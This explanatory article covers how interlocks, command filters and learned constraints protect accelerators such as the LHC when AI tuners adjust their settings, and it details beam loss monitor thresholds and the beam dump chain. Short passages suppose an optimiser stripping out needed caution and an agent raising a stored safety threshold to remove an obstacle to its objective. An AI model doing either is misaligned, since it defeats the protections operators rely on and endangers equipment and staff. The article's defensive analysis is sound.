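# Hardware interlocks and learned constraints when AI tunes dangerous physical experiments

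## Tuning a machine that can damage itself

Large physics experiments have hundreds or thousands of adjustable settings, and software now chooses many of them. An algorithm tries a setting on a particle accelerator, a fusion device, a quantum processor or a robotic chemistry bench, measures what happens, and tries another. Usually a bad choice wastes a few minutes, but on some machines it can cut open a vacuum pipe or injure somebody, so something has to keep the search away from those settings. The tuning algorithm can do this itself if it has learned what to avoid, a program can check each command before it reaches the hardware, or a separate device can stop the machine whatever the algorithm does.

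Accelerator engineers have written more about this problem than most. They use the term machine protection for the systems that keep an accelerator from damaging itself, as distinct from those that protect people. *Introduction to Machine Protection* (Schmidt, 2016) traces the published record to 1967, when staff at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center described a radiation detector that ran the full 3 km of their machine and switched off the beam when radiation at any point grew too high.

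### How an accelerator works

An accelerator takes charged particles, usually electrons, protons or heavier ions, from a source and raises their energy. It does this with radio-frequency cavities, metal chambers in which an electric field switches direction at a set frequency. CERN's *How an accelerator works* explains that this timing gathers the particles into closely spaced bunches. The bunches travel through a metal beam pipe under very high vacuum, so that they do not collide with gas. Magnets bend and focus the beam and make small corrections to its course. At the end the beam strikes a target or, in a collider, meets a second beam coming the other way.

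In a linear accelerator, each particle passes through once, so operators can stop the beam by switching off the source. A storage ring is harder to stop because the beam already inside it may circulate for hours. Fast magnets usually steer that beam out of the ring and into a beam dump, a block built to absorb it.

Many of the figures below come from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a ring of about 27 km at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. According to CERN, a chain of smaller machines accelerates protons to 450 GeV (billion electronvolts) before they enter the LHC. The LHC then raised them to 6.8 TeV, about fifteen times that energy. It is not running now. CERN Courier's *The LHC completes its third run* (2026) dates its last beams before a long upgrade shutdown to 27 June 2026.

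### The tuning problem

Write x for the list of settings under the tuner's control, such as magnet currents and cavity phases. Write f(x) for the quantity to improve, perhaps the beam intensity at the end of the line. Then there are quantities g₁(x), g₂(x) and so on, such as the radiation from escaping particles or the temperature of a component, each of which must stay below a limit L. The task is to

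maximise f(x), subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ Lᵢ for every i.

*Bayesian Optimization Algorithms for Accelerator Physics* (Roussel, Edelen and colleagues, 2024) uses this formulation, with small differences in notation. On a real machine every trial sends current through real magnets, so the limits have to hold at each x the search visits, whereas in a simulation only the final answer has to respect them.

The tuner has no formula for f or g. It can learn their values only by setting the machine and taking noisy measurements. The machine also drifts as temperature and humidity change, so yesterday's best x may be mediocre today. With ten possible values for each of 19 settings, there are 10¹⁹ candidates. Most important for safety, Roussel and colleagues add that operators often do not know the limits in terms of x before the search begins. For example, they may know how much beam loss is too much but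 not which combinations of currents produce it.

Laboratories automate tuning because people do it slowly and experts are scarce. A modern machine has hundreds to thousands of independently controlled elements, according to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (Anzalone, 2026). The Advanced Light Source is a storage ring in Berkeley, California, that produces intense light for experiments. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ring's control system gives access to more than 230,000 channels.

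In *Bayesian Optimization of The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider Luminosity via s* Control*, Gu, Coe and colleagues (2026) let an optimiser (any algorithm that chooses machine settings to improve a measured objective) adjust the power supplies around an ion source at Brookhaven National Laboratory. It tuned ten settings on one stretch of beamline, then nine on another, then all 19 together. Each step took about 46 seconds, with up to 14 for the power supplies to settle and the rest to average four readings. The first two stages raised the beam intensity by roughly 70% over the default settings. The clear gain was in time, since an experienced operator could have reached about the same level by hand but would have needed one to two weeks, while each automated stage took a few hours. When the same group used the optimiser on the collider itself, the best settings it found beat the default by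 less than the measurement noise.

Gu and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, the first of three kinds of AI tuner now used on accelerators. The algorithm fits a statistical model to the measurements so far. For any untried x, the model gives a predicted value of f and an uncertainty. A second function scores each candidate, favouring settings with good predicted values or high uncertainty. The algorithm tries the candidate with the highest score, adds the new measurement to the model and repeats the cycle. The method needs few measurements, which suits a machine where each one takes most of a minute.

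Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule that maps the machine's current state to the next adjustment, whereas Bayesian optimisation produces a single good x. The policy is learned through long trial and error, often in simulation, with a numerical reward for good results. Training takes much more computation than using the policy afterwards. Anzalone describes policies, trained entirely in simulation, that set the beam at a small accelerator in Hamburg about ten times faster than two experienced operators, although the operators ended slightly closer to the target.

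The newest kind is the language-model agent, which takes a request in ordinary words, then writes and runs the control code. One such agent already works at the Advanced Light Source. In *Autonomous discovery of accelerator commissioning algorithms*, Hellert (2026) had an agent rewrite the procedure for capturing a first beam in a simulated ring. The published expert procedure needed 207.5 injections on average, and the best rewritten version needed about 20. Hellert notes that the expert version was designed to be robust, not to save injections, and that most of the improvement came from removing cautious or redundant steps. This does no harm in a simulator, but an optimiser will tend to remove any caution its objective does not reward, and some of that caution may be necessary on a real machine.

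### Energy, release time and risk

The energy stored in a beam is the number of bunches times the particles per bunch times the energy per particle. The LHC was designed for 2,808 bunches of 1.15 × 10¹¹ protons at 7 TeV, or about a millionth of a joule per proton. In *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, Sakharov (2026) calculates that each of the two beams would store 362 megajoules (MJ). The stored energy later exceeded the design value. CERN (2025) lists 2,340 bunches of 1.6 × 10¹¹ protons for 2025, which comes to about 408 MJ per beam at 6.8 TeV.

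*Machine Protection* (Schmidt, 2016) estimates that one megajoule can heat and melt about 1.5 kg of copper. The design beam could therefore melt more than half a tonne. Even a single batch of protons entering the LHC, at the much lower injection energy, can carry about 2 MJ, enough to melt 3 kg of copper.

The danger from these energies depends on how quickly they are released. Schmidt observes that 362 MJ is also the energy in 15 kg of chocolate, but a beam can release it in about 10 microseconds. Sakharov calculates that a beam lost over one turn of the ring, which takes 89 microseconds, would deliver about 4 × 10¹² watts. The danger also depends on where the energy lands. At 7 TeV, a sudden loss of 5% of one bunch, or roughly 6 kilojoules, could damage a superconducting coil. The LHC's magnets store far more energy than its beams, close to 10 gigajoules, but in separate circuits spread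 around the tunnel, so no single point can receive it all at once.

Linear accelerators store little energy in the beam but deliver power continuously. The European Spallation Source in Sweden has a design power of 5 megawatts. Schmidt calculates that at one point along the accelerator, a stray beam of 2 mm radius would begin to melt metal after about 200 microseconds, so the protection should cut the beam in about a tenth of that time. An optimiser that takes 46 seconds per step is too slow to do this. Some learned controllers are fast enough, since engineers can compile a small neural network onto a chip that responds within microseconds. Speed therefore rules out only some tuners as the last line of defence, though many, and the case for separate hardware has to rest on more than speed.

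Engineers define risk as consequence times probability. Schmidt gives the example of a bending magnet's power supply at the Spallation Source, which has a probability of failure of about 0.1 a year. If it fails, the beam hits the wall of the vacuum chamber, and the consequence is measured in repair costs, days of lost operation, and the radiation dose to the repair workers. An automated tuner mostly affects the probability, because it uses settings that nobody has tried. It can also raise the consequence if it controls beam intensity.

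### People, environment, equipment and uptime

Schmidt ranks three aims of protection: people first, then the environment, then the equipment. Different systems usually serve these aims. The main way to protect people is to keep everyone outside a boundary while the beam is on, which an access system enforces with its own interlocks. At the LHC, this system is separate from the one that guards against the energy stored in the beam and magnets. An AI tuner that only adjusts magnets normally has no need to interact with the access system, and most of what follows about accelerators concerns equipment.

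A fourth consideration is uptime, which both damage and protection can reduce. Damage reduces it most, since repairs to a superconducting machine take months. But every protective device can also cause a false trip, as when a faulty temperature sensor reads high and shuts off a healthy magnet. Hellert and colleagues say that any beam interruption at the Advanced Light Source lasts 30 minutes or more, sometimes several hours, while dozens of experiments wait. Wenninger (2026), in *Obtaining a record luminosity production in the Large Hadron Collider in 2025*, gives 1.8 hours as the shortest time from a beam dump at the LHC to the next data taking. Schmidt draws uptime as a curve that rises and then falls as protection increases. With no protection, damage keeps the machine down, and with too much, some interlock is always tripped and the machine never starts. Operators who lose two hours to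 each false trip have a constant incentive to loosen the limits, and scoring a tuner on beam delivered creates the same incentive.

### Three places to put a limit

Consider one hazard, a set of steering magnets adjusted so that the beam scrapes the wall of the pipe.

A learned constraint is a limit that the tuning algorithm estimates from data, or absorbs in training, and applies to its own choices. After some trials, the algorithm has a model of how beam loss depends on all the magnet currents together, and it skips settings where the model predicts too much loss. This is the only one of the three mechanisms that can find a boundary nobody knew beforehand, and it lets the search continue right up to that boundary. However, the estimate is least reliable at the start, when there is the least data. The usual method in reinforcement learning is weaker still, because it subtracts a penalty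 from the reward for each violation, and the policy learns to weigh that penalty against other gains. Anzalone argues that such penalties cannot enforce limits on beam loss or magnet current, because one violation may do irreversible damage. He nonetheless finds that accelerator projects rely mostly on penalties and on clipping the size of each adjustment.

A command filter is software that checks each command against fixed rules before it reaches the hardware. For example, the framework beneath the Advanced Light Source agent lets a laboratory set a permitted range for each channel and list the channels that the agent may or may not write to. A filter needs no training data and applies the same rules from the first trial onward. However, it checks only the commands, not the beam, and twenty magnets that are each within range can together steer the beam into the wall. Sakharov notes that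 two acceptable states of a machine may have no acceptable path between them, so a filter that checks only the endpoints can miss a danger in the transition. A filter also cannot respond when a power supply fails after receiving a permitted command.

An interlock is a device that stops or blocks operation when a measured condition is violated, independently of the person or program giving commands. In the example, when a beam loss monitor, a radiation detector beside the pipe, registers escaping particles, the interlock removes the beam. It responds the same way whether the cause is an optimiser, a tired operator or a broken power supply. But an interlock can act only after something has begun to go wrong and a sensor has detected it. Some failures happen too fast for any sensor to help. If a fast injection magnet misfires, the only defence is a solid absorber already in the path of the misdirected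 beam.

The absorber and the interlock both enforce hard limits, which the tuning algorithm can neither change nor override. A learned constraint is not a hard limit. A command filter can resemble one because its rules are fixed, but it is a program between the tuning algorithm and the machine, and its protection is only as reliable as the guarantee that every command passes through it.

### When a fixed limit still depends on the tuner

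A fixed limit stored in separate hardware can still fail at the same time as the tuner. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016) defines it as one or more events that make two or more supposedly separate channels fail at once. It gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, whose backup guidance unit ran the same software as the primary and shut down because of the same error.

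An AI tuner and its interlock may share a sensor. Suppose both read the same beam loss monitor, and its cable breaks so that it reads zero. Settings that cause losses now appear to cause none, so the tuner moves into them and the interlock does not stop it. A read-only copy of the signal would prevent the tuner from tampering with the monitor, but neither system would detect the losses.

The limit check and the optimiser may also run on the same computer, where a crash or a full disk can disable both. Schmidt's design principles rule this out for critical functions, which should not depend on complex software running under an operating system or on the general computer network. Where a dependence remains, its failure should stop the machine. For example, operation must stop if somebody unplugs the cable that triggers the beam dump.

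The command path is the easiest of these to overlook. A tuner or agent with broad write access can change a threshold stored in the control system, either by mistake or because raising it removes an obstacle to the objective. Schmidt therefore adds the rule that nobody should be able to change the most critical parameters remotely. The protection system's own authority can be limited too. The one at the Linac Coherent Light Source, an X-ray laser at Stanford, can lower the beam rate that the operators have requested but can never raise it.

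Real installations follow these principles to varying degrees. International safety standards recommend keeping safety functions separate from the control system but allow the two to be combined under certain rules. In Carrone's comparison of personnel and machine protection, staff can load new code into a personnel protection system only on site, through a local connection. They can load machine protection code over the network, and Carrone acknowledges that someone could do so from the controls network, by accident or as sabotage. On such a network, the interlock's independence from an AI agent depends on the agent's write permissions.

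## Beam loss monitors and how their thresholds are set

An interlock that no tuner can override still has to detect the danger. At the LHC, beam loss monitors do much of this detection. Engineers would rather detect a failing magnet or power supply before it disturbs the beam, but some losses, such as those from dust falling into the beam, give no earlier sign. Lindstrom, Bélanger and colleagues say in *Fast Failures in the LHC and the future High Luminosity LHC* (2020) that only the loss monitors can detect these events and trigger a dump. Each monitor has a set of stored thresholds that a tuning algorithm cannot change. However, engineers derive these from simulations and experiments, and some thresholds have turned out to be wrong.

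### From a lost proton to a withdrawn permit

A steering error can send some protons into the wall of the beam pipe inside a magnet. Each proton strikes an atomic nucleus in the metal, and the fragments strike more nuclei, producing a shower of secondary particles. The shower heats the magnet, and part of it reaches a monitor outside.

The standard monitor is an ionisation chamber, a sealed cylinder of nitrogen. *Beam Loss Monitoring System for the LHC* (Holzer, Dehning and colleagues, 2005) describes it as about 50 cm long and 9 cm across, with a sensitive volume of 1.5 litres and a stack of aluminium plates half a centimetre apart. A shower particle crossing the gas knocks electrons off the nitrogen molecules. A voltage of 1.5 kV pulls the electrons to the plates in about 300 nanoseconds and the heavier ions in about 80 microseconds. The resulting current rises with the radiation dose.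 A leaking chamber still works, because air gives nearly the same signal as nitrogen.

The current from a monitor can range from 10 picoamperes to 1 milliampere, according to *The Beam Loss Monitoring System after LHC Long Shutdown 2 at CERN* (Saccani, Effinger and colleagues, 2022). Electronics in the tunnel turn it into pulses whose frequency rises with the current, count the pulses over 40 microseconds, and send the count to the surface by optical fibre. A circuit board there adds up the counts over 12 sliding time windows, ranging from 40 microseconds to 83.9 seconds. These totals, called running sums, give 12 average dose rates in grays per second (one gray is one joule of radiation energy absorbed per kilogram). If any average exceeds its own threshold, the board withdraws the beam permit, a signal that must be continuously present for beam to be allowed, and the beam is dumped.

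Saccani and colleagues report how long the monitors take to request a beam dump. In 2022 CERN closed collimators, pairs of movable blocks that intercept stray particles, and injected a small bunch into them. Most dump requests took 30 to 88 microseconds. Two took longer, about 114 and 177 microseconds, because engineers had fitted filters to those detectors. All came within 267 microseconds, the time the beam takes to make three turns.

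Schmidt notes that one monitor over its threshold is enough to dump the LHC's beams. At HERA, an earlier superconducting proton ring in Hamburg, four monitors had to exceed theirs. *Beam Loss Monitors* (2020) explains that requiring several monitors prevents a single faulty detector from causing a false trip, but the most sensitive places may then need several times as many monitors, since a very localised loss may reach only one.

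### Why the monitors stand where they do

Published counts of the LHC's monitors range from about 3,600 to 4,000, too few to cover all 27 km equally well. In the system's functional specification, *On the Measurement of the Beam Losses in the LHC Rings*, Jeanneret and Burkhardt (2004) warned that a shower's signal falls by orders of magnitude over a few metres. The designers therefore had to predict where protons would be lost, using two kinds of simulation.

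Tracking simulations follow protons through a model of the magnets and the pipe's inner dimensions until they hit something. In the long curved stretches of the ring, called arcs, the losses peak at the entrance to each quadrupole, a magnet that focuses the beam. Dehning (2016), in *Beam Loss Monitors at LHC*, attributes this to the beam being widest and steering errors being largest there. The pipe's aperture also changes at the joint between magnets, and a misaligned magnet can narrow it further.

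Shower simulations start from those impact points and calculate where the secondary particles come out. The signal outside the magnet peaks about a metre downstream of the impact. It is strongest at the height of the beam pipes, where the two beams are also easiest to tell apart. The original design therefore put six monitors around each arc quadrupole, three for each beam. Others went behind the collimators, near the injection and dump equipment, and at the narrowest points around the experiments.

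This layout left a coverage gap, a dangerous condition that the installed sensors or rules cannot detect or, as here, detect only poorly. The bending magnets, which make up more than 85% of the arcs, had no monitors along them. The designers did not expect dust to matter in a proton collider, because the beam quickly ionises a grain and repels it. Lechner, Bélanger and colleagues (2021), in *Study of dust-induced beam losses in the cryogenic arcs*, attribute about a hundred beam dumps and eight quenches to dust in the first two operating periods. A quench is the sudden loss of superconductivity in a magnet, which then heats up and must be shut down. Recovering from a quench took 8 to 12 hours.

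Dust can fall into the beam anywhere, and a shower that starts in a bending magnet is weak by the time it reaches the next quadrupole. To protect the bending magnets with monitors at the quadrupoles, CERN would have had to set the thresholds far below what the quadrupoles needed. Instead, during the 2013–2015 shutdown, it moved 816 monitors to positions above the joints between bending magnets. Jones (2020), in *Beam Diagnostic Examples from High Energy Colliders*, reports that this increased sensitivity to dust events in those magnets thirtyfold and left enough monitors to protect the quadrupoles.

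### Why one monitor needs 384 thresholds

The quench level is the smallest local deposit of energy that makes a magnet quench, or of power if the loss is steady. It depends on how long the loss lasts. *Testing Beam-Induced Quench Levels of LHC Superconducting Magnets in Run 1* (Auchmann, Baer and colleagues, 2015) divides losses into three ranges by duration.

In a loss shorter than about 50 microseconds, the heat has no time to leave the superconducting cable. Only the total energy matters, and the limit depends on the cable's own heat capacity. Between 50 microseconds and about 5 seconds, liquid helium in the gaps of the cable absorbs much of the heat. In a longer loss, heat escapes through the cable's insulation at a limited rate, so what matters is the power. If P is the highest average power the coil can take during a loss of duration t, then at the two extremes

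P ≈ Q/t for very short losses, and P ≈ P₀ for steady ones,

where Q is the energy the cable can absorb by itself and P₀ is the rate at which the helium can carry heat away.

Dehning puts the tolerable rate for short losses at about 10,000 times the limit for steady losses. At that rate, a 100-microsecond burst deposits only as much energy as one second of loss at the steady limit.

The threshold must also fall as the beam gains energy. Jeanneret and Burkhardt estimated the steady quench limit at 8 × 10⁸ protons per metre per second at 450 GeV but only 8 × 10⁶ at 7 TeV. Each proton carries about 15 times more energy at 7 TeV, and its shower is narrower, so the peak energy density in the coil is about 70 times higher. The magnets also carry more current at high beam energy and can warm up less before they quench.

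The electronics therefore store thresholds for 12 time windows at each of 32 beam energies, or 384 for every monitor. One board handles 16 monitors and holds 16 × 12 × 32 = 6,144 thresholds, which take up 8,192 words of 32 bits in its memory. Engineers do not calculate every table separately. Monitors that protect similar equipment and respond in a similar way form a family with a common master table. Morales (2023), in *BLM thresholds and beam losses for protons and ions*, gives the rule for each monitor:

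applied threshold = master threshold × monitor factor,

where the monitor factor lies between 0 and 1. It lets CERN tighten or loosen one detector without recalculating the table.

### The same loss in different windows

Morales lists the limits that CERN used in 2023 for the collimators that remove protons straying sideways from the beam. The monitors measure dose rates, but engineers know from tests how much signal each lost proton produces at these collimators, so they can state the limits as beam power lost. The table below gives the limits for the four longest windows, with a monitor factor of 0.6. The other columns show the highest average each window would reach in three hypothetical constant-rate losses if nothing stopped the beam.

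| Time window | Limit | 2 MJ lost in 5 s | 2 MJ lost in 10 s | 6 MJ lost in 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.31 s | 300 kW | 400 kW | 200 kW | 100 kW |
| 5.24 s | 300 kW | 382 kW | 200 kW | 100 kW |
| 20.97 s | 143 kW | 95 kW | 95 kW | 100 kW |
| 83.89 s | 60 kW | 24 kW | 24 kW | 72 kW |

A loss of 2 MJ, about half a percent of a full beam, exceeds the limits in the two shorter windows if it occurs over 5 seconds, but not in the two longer ones. In practice, the 1.31-second window would trip after about one second, when the beam had lost only 0.4 MJ. The same 2 MJ spread over 10 seconds stays within all four limits. A steady loss of 100 kW never exceeds the limits in the three shorter windows, but it trips the longest one after about 50 seconds. A single threshold could not both stop this slow loss and allow brief peaks that the collimators can withstand. At 300 kW it would let the slow loss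 continue indefinitely, and at 60 kW it would dump the beam during those peaks.

CERN found these limits partly by trial. At the start of 2023, the monitor factor was 0.4. In April and May, four dumps occurred at losses between 12 and 135 kW, all below the power the thresholds were meant to allow. CERN raised the factor and corrected some master tables. The next dump of this kind came at 309 kW, close to the intended 300 kW.

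### Quench level and damage level

The thresholds for superconducting magnets are meant to prevent quenches, which normally do no damage because a separate system detects them and protects the coil. Jeanneret and Burkhardt estimated that a loss lasting one millisecond would have to reach 320 times the quench level at 450 GeV, and 1,000 times at 7 TeV, to damage components. For steady losses, they estimated about 5 times the quench level at 450 GeV and 25 times at 7 TeV. They proposed dumping the beam at 0.3 to 0.4 of the quench level.

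Dumping the beam before a magnet quenches saves time. A dump can interrupt data taking for as little as two hours, while a quench takes 6 to 12 hours to recover from and replacing a damaged magnet takes weeks or months. The margin between quench and damage also allows for error. Jeanneret and Burkhardt accepted that the first simulated calibrations might be wrong by a factor of five, and the loss can grow for several turns before the beam is gone. In a short loss, the damage level is a few hundred times the quench level, so errors of that size should cause a quench at worst. The margin is smaller for steady losses, but the quench protection and cryogenic systems have time to respond.

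The quench level is hard to measure because a heater attached to the coil would change how the coil cools. Auchmann and colleagues instead reconstructed real quenches, some accidental and some deliberate. In one test in 2008, operators steered 2 × 10⁹ protons into a bending magnet and quenched it. A shower simulation reproduced the signals of the downstream monitors to within 20%, which gave some confidence in its estimate that the heat inside the coil was at most 36 millijoules per cubic centimetre. A separate model of the cable predicted a quench at 38 millijoules per cubic centimetre. The two values agree closely, but the group cautions against expecting 10% accuracy in general.

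CERN has since given up part of the margin to gain uptime. It originally planned to set thresholds in the arcs at 30% of the quench level. By 2022, for windows up to 2.5 milliseconds, the master table was set at three times the quench level and the monitor factor at 0.333, so the system dumped the beam only when losses reached the estimated quench level. Morales explains that the machine runs best if it avoids dumps caused by dust and tolerates some quenches. Many dust events last only one or two turns, while removing the beam can take about three turns after detection. In the fastest events, a dump therefore comes too late to prevent a quench, and it wastes hours if no quench was going to happen. This policy is acceptable only because magnets quench at losses far below those that would damage them. Collimators have no quench level, so CERN sets their thresholds from estimates of what would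 damage them.

### When the beam is lost in an unexpected way

A monitor measures dose outside the magnet, whereas the quench depends on heat in the coil. For a short loss, the link between them is

threshold dose = quench energy density × (chamber dose per lost proton ÷ peak energy density in the coil per lost proton).

The ratio in brackets comes from simulating one kind of beam loss. If protons are lost in another way, the same reading can correspond to much more or much less heat in the coil.

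In May 2023 a faulty vacuum component left extra gas near the ATLAS experiment. Protons struck the gas, and a monitor on a nearby focusing magnet triggered several beam dumps. Lechner and Salvachua (2024) explain in *Recap of BLM threshold changes in 2023 due to failure in VMBG* that the monitor's thresholds had been set for protons hitting the pipe directly. CERN replaced the part and raised the monitor factor from 0.16 to 0.25. The next day the machine coordinator asked for a further increase, but the protection experts wanted to study the quench risk first. The study took three days and found that the gas collisions should not quench the magnet. By then the vacuum had improved, and CERN left the threshold unchanged.

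Another mistaken assumption lasted much longer. Some protons fall out of step with the accelerating field, and collimators catch them when the energy starts to rise. The thresholds for a superconducting magnet downstream were based on a badly steered beam hitting the magnet itself, but the magnet received only showers from collimators several metres upstream. Morales Vigo, Carra and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Loss Limit in the Off-Momentum Collimation Section of the LHC*, found that this mismatch restricted losses at the collimators to about 60 kW. In 2025 they raised the thresholds for a test and increased the losses in steps, reaching about 350 kW in the first session and 500 kW several times in the second. No magnet quenched, and CERN raised the operational thresholds in 2026.

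Both thresholds were too strict, and the only harm was lost time. But a threshold can also be too loose. Before the LHC's lead-ion run in 2023, CERN examined whether the proton thresholds would suit a set of collimators near the experiments. For steady losses, they would have allowed 500 watts, which Morales describes as above the presumed damage limit. CERN kept the monitor factor at 0.4 to limit the loss to 200 watts, pending simulations.

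The lead ions caused further trouble because CERN was using bent silicon crystals to steer stray ions into absorbers. A well-aligned crystal sends nearly all the stray ions to the absorber, but a slightly misaligned one lets more of them reach the magnets. Repeated dumps prompted more than 15 threshold changes during that run (CERN, 2024). *BLM Signal Thresholds for Ion Operation during the LHC Run 3* (Morales Vigo, Salvachua and colleagues, 2025) describes separate groups of monitors for well-aligned and misaligned crystals, with master limits of about 60 and 15 kW. The monitor factor started at 0.6, and the plan was to raise it if operation required and no magnet quenched, and to lower it after a quench.

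These thresholds are therefore estimates from data, like learned constraints, but people review each change to them and the tuning algorithm has no part in it. An optimiser that tries unfamiliar magnet settings may lose beam in ways nobody has simulated. The threshold will still be a hard limit on the optimiser, but it may be set at the wrong level for that kind of loss.

### What the monitors can miss

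The weakest part of each monitor's electronics is the first stage, a single analogue channel. Dehning says that CERN found no way to split the chamber's signal between two circuits while preserving its range of nine orders of magnitude, so the channel is built from circuits with a low failure rate. The logic after it is triplicated, and two optical links carry the result to the surface. If the analogue channel fails unnoticed, a neighbouring monitor may detect some of the same shower, but there is no second reading from that spot.

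A monitor can also saturate. Its electronics cannot register more than 23 grays per second, and losing about 7 × 10⁸ protons on a primary collimator within 40 microseconds is enough to reach that limit. Losses during injection at one type of collimator caused 42 dumps in 2023. CERN raised the factor for the affected monitors on one beam to its maximum of 1, and the detectors' range prevented any further increase. One proposal was a temporary mask, a setting that makes the protection system ignore a chosen interlock input. Morales rejected it because the existing function would have masked every monitor at the collimators in that part of the ring. The preferred solution was to add monitors farther from the centre of the particle shower.

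Only a fixed absorber can protect against a misfiring injection magnet. In that case, the beam loss monitors just help engineers work out afterwards what happened.

Lindstrom and colleagues describe a planned monitor that would reduce the dependence on one type of detector by measuring the total circulating current and requesting a dump when that current falls too quickly. It would have no blind spots around the ring, since a proton lost anywhere lowers the current, but it is far less sensitive than loss monitors. The proposed trip level is 3 × 10¹¹ protons lost in one turn, whereas loss monitors can register a shower from as few as 10⁴ to 10⁵. At 7 TeV the trip level corresponds to about a third of a megajoule, enough to quench magnets but below the 1 MJ that Lindstrom and colleagues treat as critical for a sudden loss into the collimators.

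### Machines that must act within one pulse

In a linear accelerator, the beam often comes in pulses, each a train of bunches. *Development of a Machine Protection System for the Superconducting Beam Test Facility* (Warner, Carmichael and colleagues, 2012) describes a system designed to protect an electron accelerator at Fermilab, near Chicago. Each pulse could contain up to 3,000 bunches, arriving at a rate of three million per second. A full train could damage the machine, so the system had to cut it off within 1 to 2 microseconds, after three to six bunches. In the 40 microseconds of a single LHC count, 120 bunches would pass.

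The Fermilab design therefore used plastic that flashes when particles cross it, with a light sensor that responds in nanoseconds. On an alarm, the protection system blocks the laser that produces the electrons. The time available to stop the beam varies widely between machines. Jefferson Lab's *BLM System Introduction* (2025) describes similar light-based monitors connected to a system that turns the beam off within 50 microseconds. Warner and colleagues observed that most accelerators have no loss monitors in their superconducting sections and planned to test a chamber that could work there at very low temperature.

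### Changes for the upgraded LHC

The allowed losses had already risen before the present shutdown. According to Morales (2024), in *Beam loss limitations*, the original design report permitted 63 kW for ten seconds at injection energy, while the 2022–2026 run permitted 500 kW. The upgraded machine is due to start in 2030, with about 700 MJ in each beam. Its magnets will tolerate less heating at 7 TeV, and *LHC operation and the High-Luminosity LHC upgrade project* (2025) predicts that dust will remain the main source of sudden losses. For both reasons, CERN will have to adjust the thresholds again as it gains experience at that energy.

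The electronics are also ageing. Saccani and colleagues planned new processing boards for the current shutdown and new tunnel electronics for the one after it. A chip under development would read the detectors every 10 microseconds instead of 40, fast enough to request a dump within one turn. It should also survive a thousand times more radiation than the present electronics, so engineers could place it closer to the beam, with shorter cables that pick up less noise.

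Another part of the upgrade could reduce the warning the monitors provide. CERN has added a device that uses a hollow beam of electrons to remove the halo, the sparse outer fringe of the proton beam. With less halo, a small steering error causes less loss. But when the beam begins to drift, the halo reaches the collimators first, and the monitors detect its loss early. Without the halo, Lindstrom and colleagues warn, losses could rise from undetectable to critical in less time. They propose leaving the halo on a few bunches and adjusting the thresholds so that losses from those bunches trigger the dump early enough.

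## How a detected loss becomes a beam dump

A beam loss monitor can only withdraw its permit. Other equipment must then pass the request around the ring, fire a set of magnets at the right instant and absorb the whole beam, all within about three turns.

### From a withdrawn permit to an empty ring

Many other devices can also stop the beam. *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC* (Wenninger, 2016) reports 189 inputs to the beam interlock system, the network that collects permits from around the ring. Their sources include magnet power supplies, vacuum valves, collimators, the experiments, the personnel access system and buttons for the operators. Each input carries only a yes or a no. The equipment that supplies it compares its measurements with its own limits, so the interlock system doesn't need to diagnose the fault.

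The inputs go to 17 electronic units called beam interlock controllers. Each one combines its inputs with a logical AND:

local permit = input 1 AND input 2 AND … AND input n.

One negative input is enough to remove the permit. Two optical loops per beam connect the controllers to the dump system, one carrying a signal at 9.375 MHz and the other at 8.375 MHz (Johnson, Martin and colleagues, 2021, *The Consolidation of the CERN Beam Interlock System*). When a controller loses its local permit, it stops the signal, and the dump system fires when the signal stops arriving. The two signals travel around the ring in opposite directions, so a dump request never travels much more than half the circumference.

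With this "permit present" logic, a cut fibre or a controller losing power removes the signal and sends the beam to the dump. If the system instead sent a signal only in an emergency, a cut cable would block the alarm and the beam would keep circulating. The safer design causes occasional false trips. Operators also cannot tell from the missing signal alone whether a controller requested the dump or the connection failed.

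CERN planned to install a second version of the system during the present shutdown. It will mark a withdrawn permit with a separate frequency of just under 1 MHz, so the absence of any signal will indicate a broken loop. *Testing Aspects of the CERN Beam Interlock System Prior to Installation* (Colinet, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) describes the old version's 15 years of operation as flawless.

The dump system cannot fire the moment the signal stops. Its 15 kicker magnets, which push the beam out of its orbit, need about 3 microseconds to reach full strength. Protons passing through during that time would get only part of the push and could hit the machine. Operators therefore keep a 3-microsecond stretch of the beam empty, called the abort gap, and the kickers fire only when it reaches them. If stray protons collect in the gap, a feedback system shakes them until they hit the collimators.

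The rest of the beam then leaves within one turn. Another 15 magnets bend it clear of the ring, and it travels several hundred metres to a carbon block about 10 m long. On the way, ten more kickers sweep it across the face of the block. Without this sweep, Wenninger notes, the beam could drill a hole a few metres deep. *Decommissioning and post-irradiation examination of the LHC beam dumps* (2025) reports that when engineers opened two used blocks, the surfaces showed minor deterioration, but the graphite sheets were intact and the solid graphite had not degraded.

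Lindstrom and colleagues give the time for each step:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Detect the fault | about 20 µs (magnet current monitor) or 80 µs (beam loss monitor) |
| Pass the request to the dump system | up to 100 µs |
| Wait for the abort gap | up to 89 µs |
| Extract the beam | 89 µs |
| Total after detection | up to 278 µs |

Some detectors take longer than the table suggests because they spend up to a few turns confirming that an abnormal reading persists before they request a dump. To allow time for this, Lindstrom and colleagues require that no fast failure cause critical losses in less than ten turns, or 0.89 milliseconds.

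While the dump system removes the beam, the interlock system stops new beam from arriving. *Beam Transfer and Machine Protection* (Kain, 2016) describes a chain of permits between the LHC and the Super Proton Synchrotron, the smaller ring that supplies it. The LHC beam permit is an input to the LHC injection permit, which is an input to the smaller ring's extraction permit, so when the LHC loses its beam permit, the smaller ring can no longer send it protons. Another signal makes equipment around the LHC save its measurements from just before the dump. CERN analyses every high-energy dump afterwards, according to *Operational experience with automated beam loss analysis in the LHC* (Wiesner, 2025).

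Dumping one beam shifts the orbit of the other, because the two beams slightly deflect each other where they pass close together. Lindstrom and colleagues expect this effect to grow as bunches become more intense. The new interlock system will shorten the delay between dumping the first beam and dumping the second from two turns to one, according to *Design Considerations for CERN's Second-Generation Beam Interlock System* (Romera, Bolton and colleagues, 2023).

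### The failure that set the time limit

Near two of the experiments, magnets known as D1 separate the beams after they have shared a pipe. These electromagnets are not superconducting, so their current falls quickly if the power supply trips. The beam is also very wide there, which makes its orbit unusually sensitive to field errors. Schmidt (2016), in *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular Machines*, works through what happens after such a trip.

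After a trip, the current and the field both decay as

B(t) = B₀ e^(−t/τ), with τ = 2.53 s.

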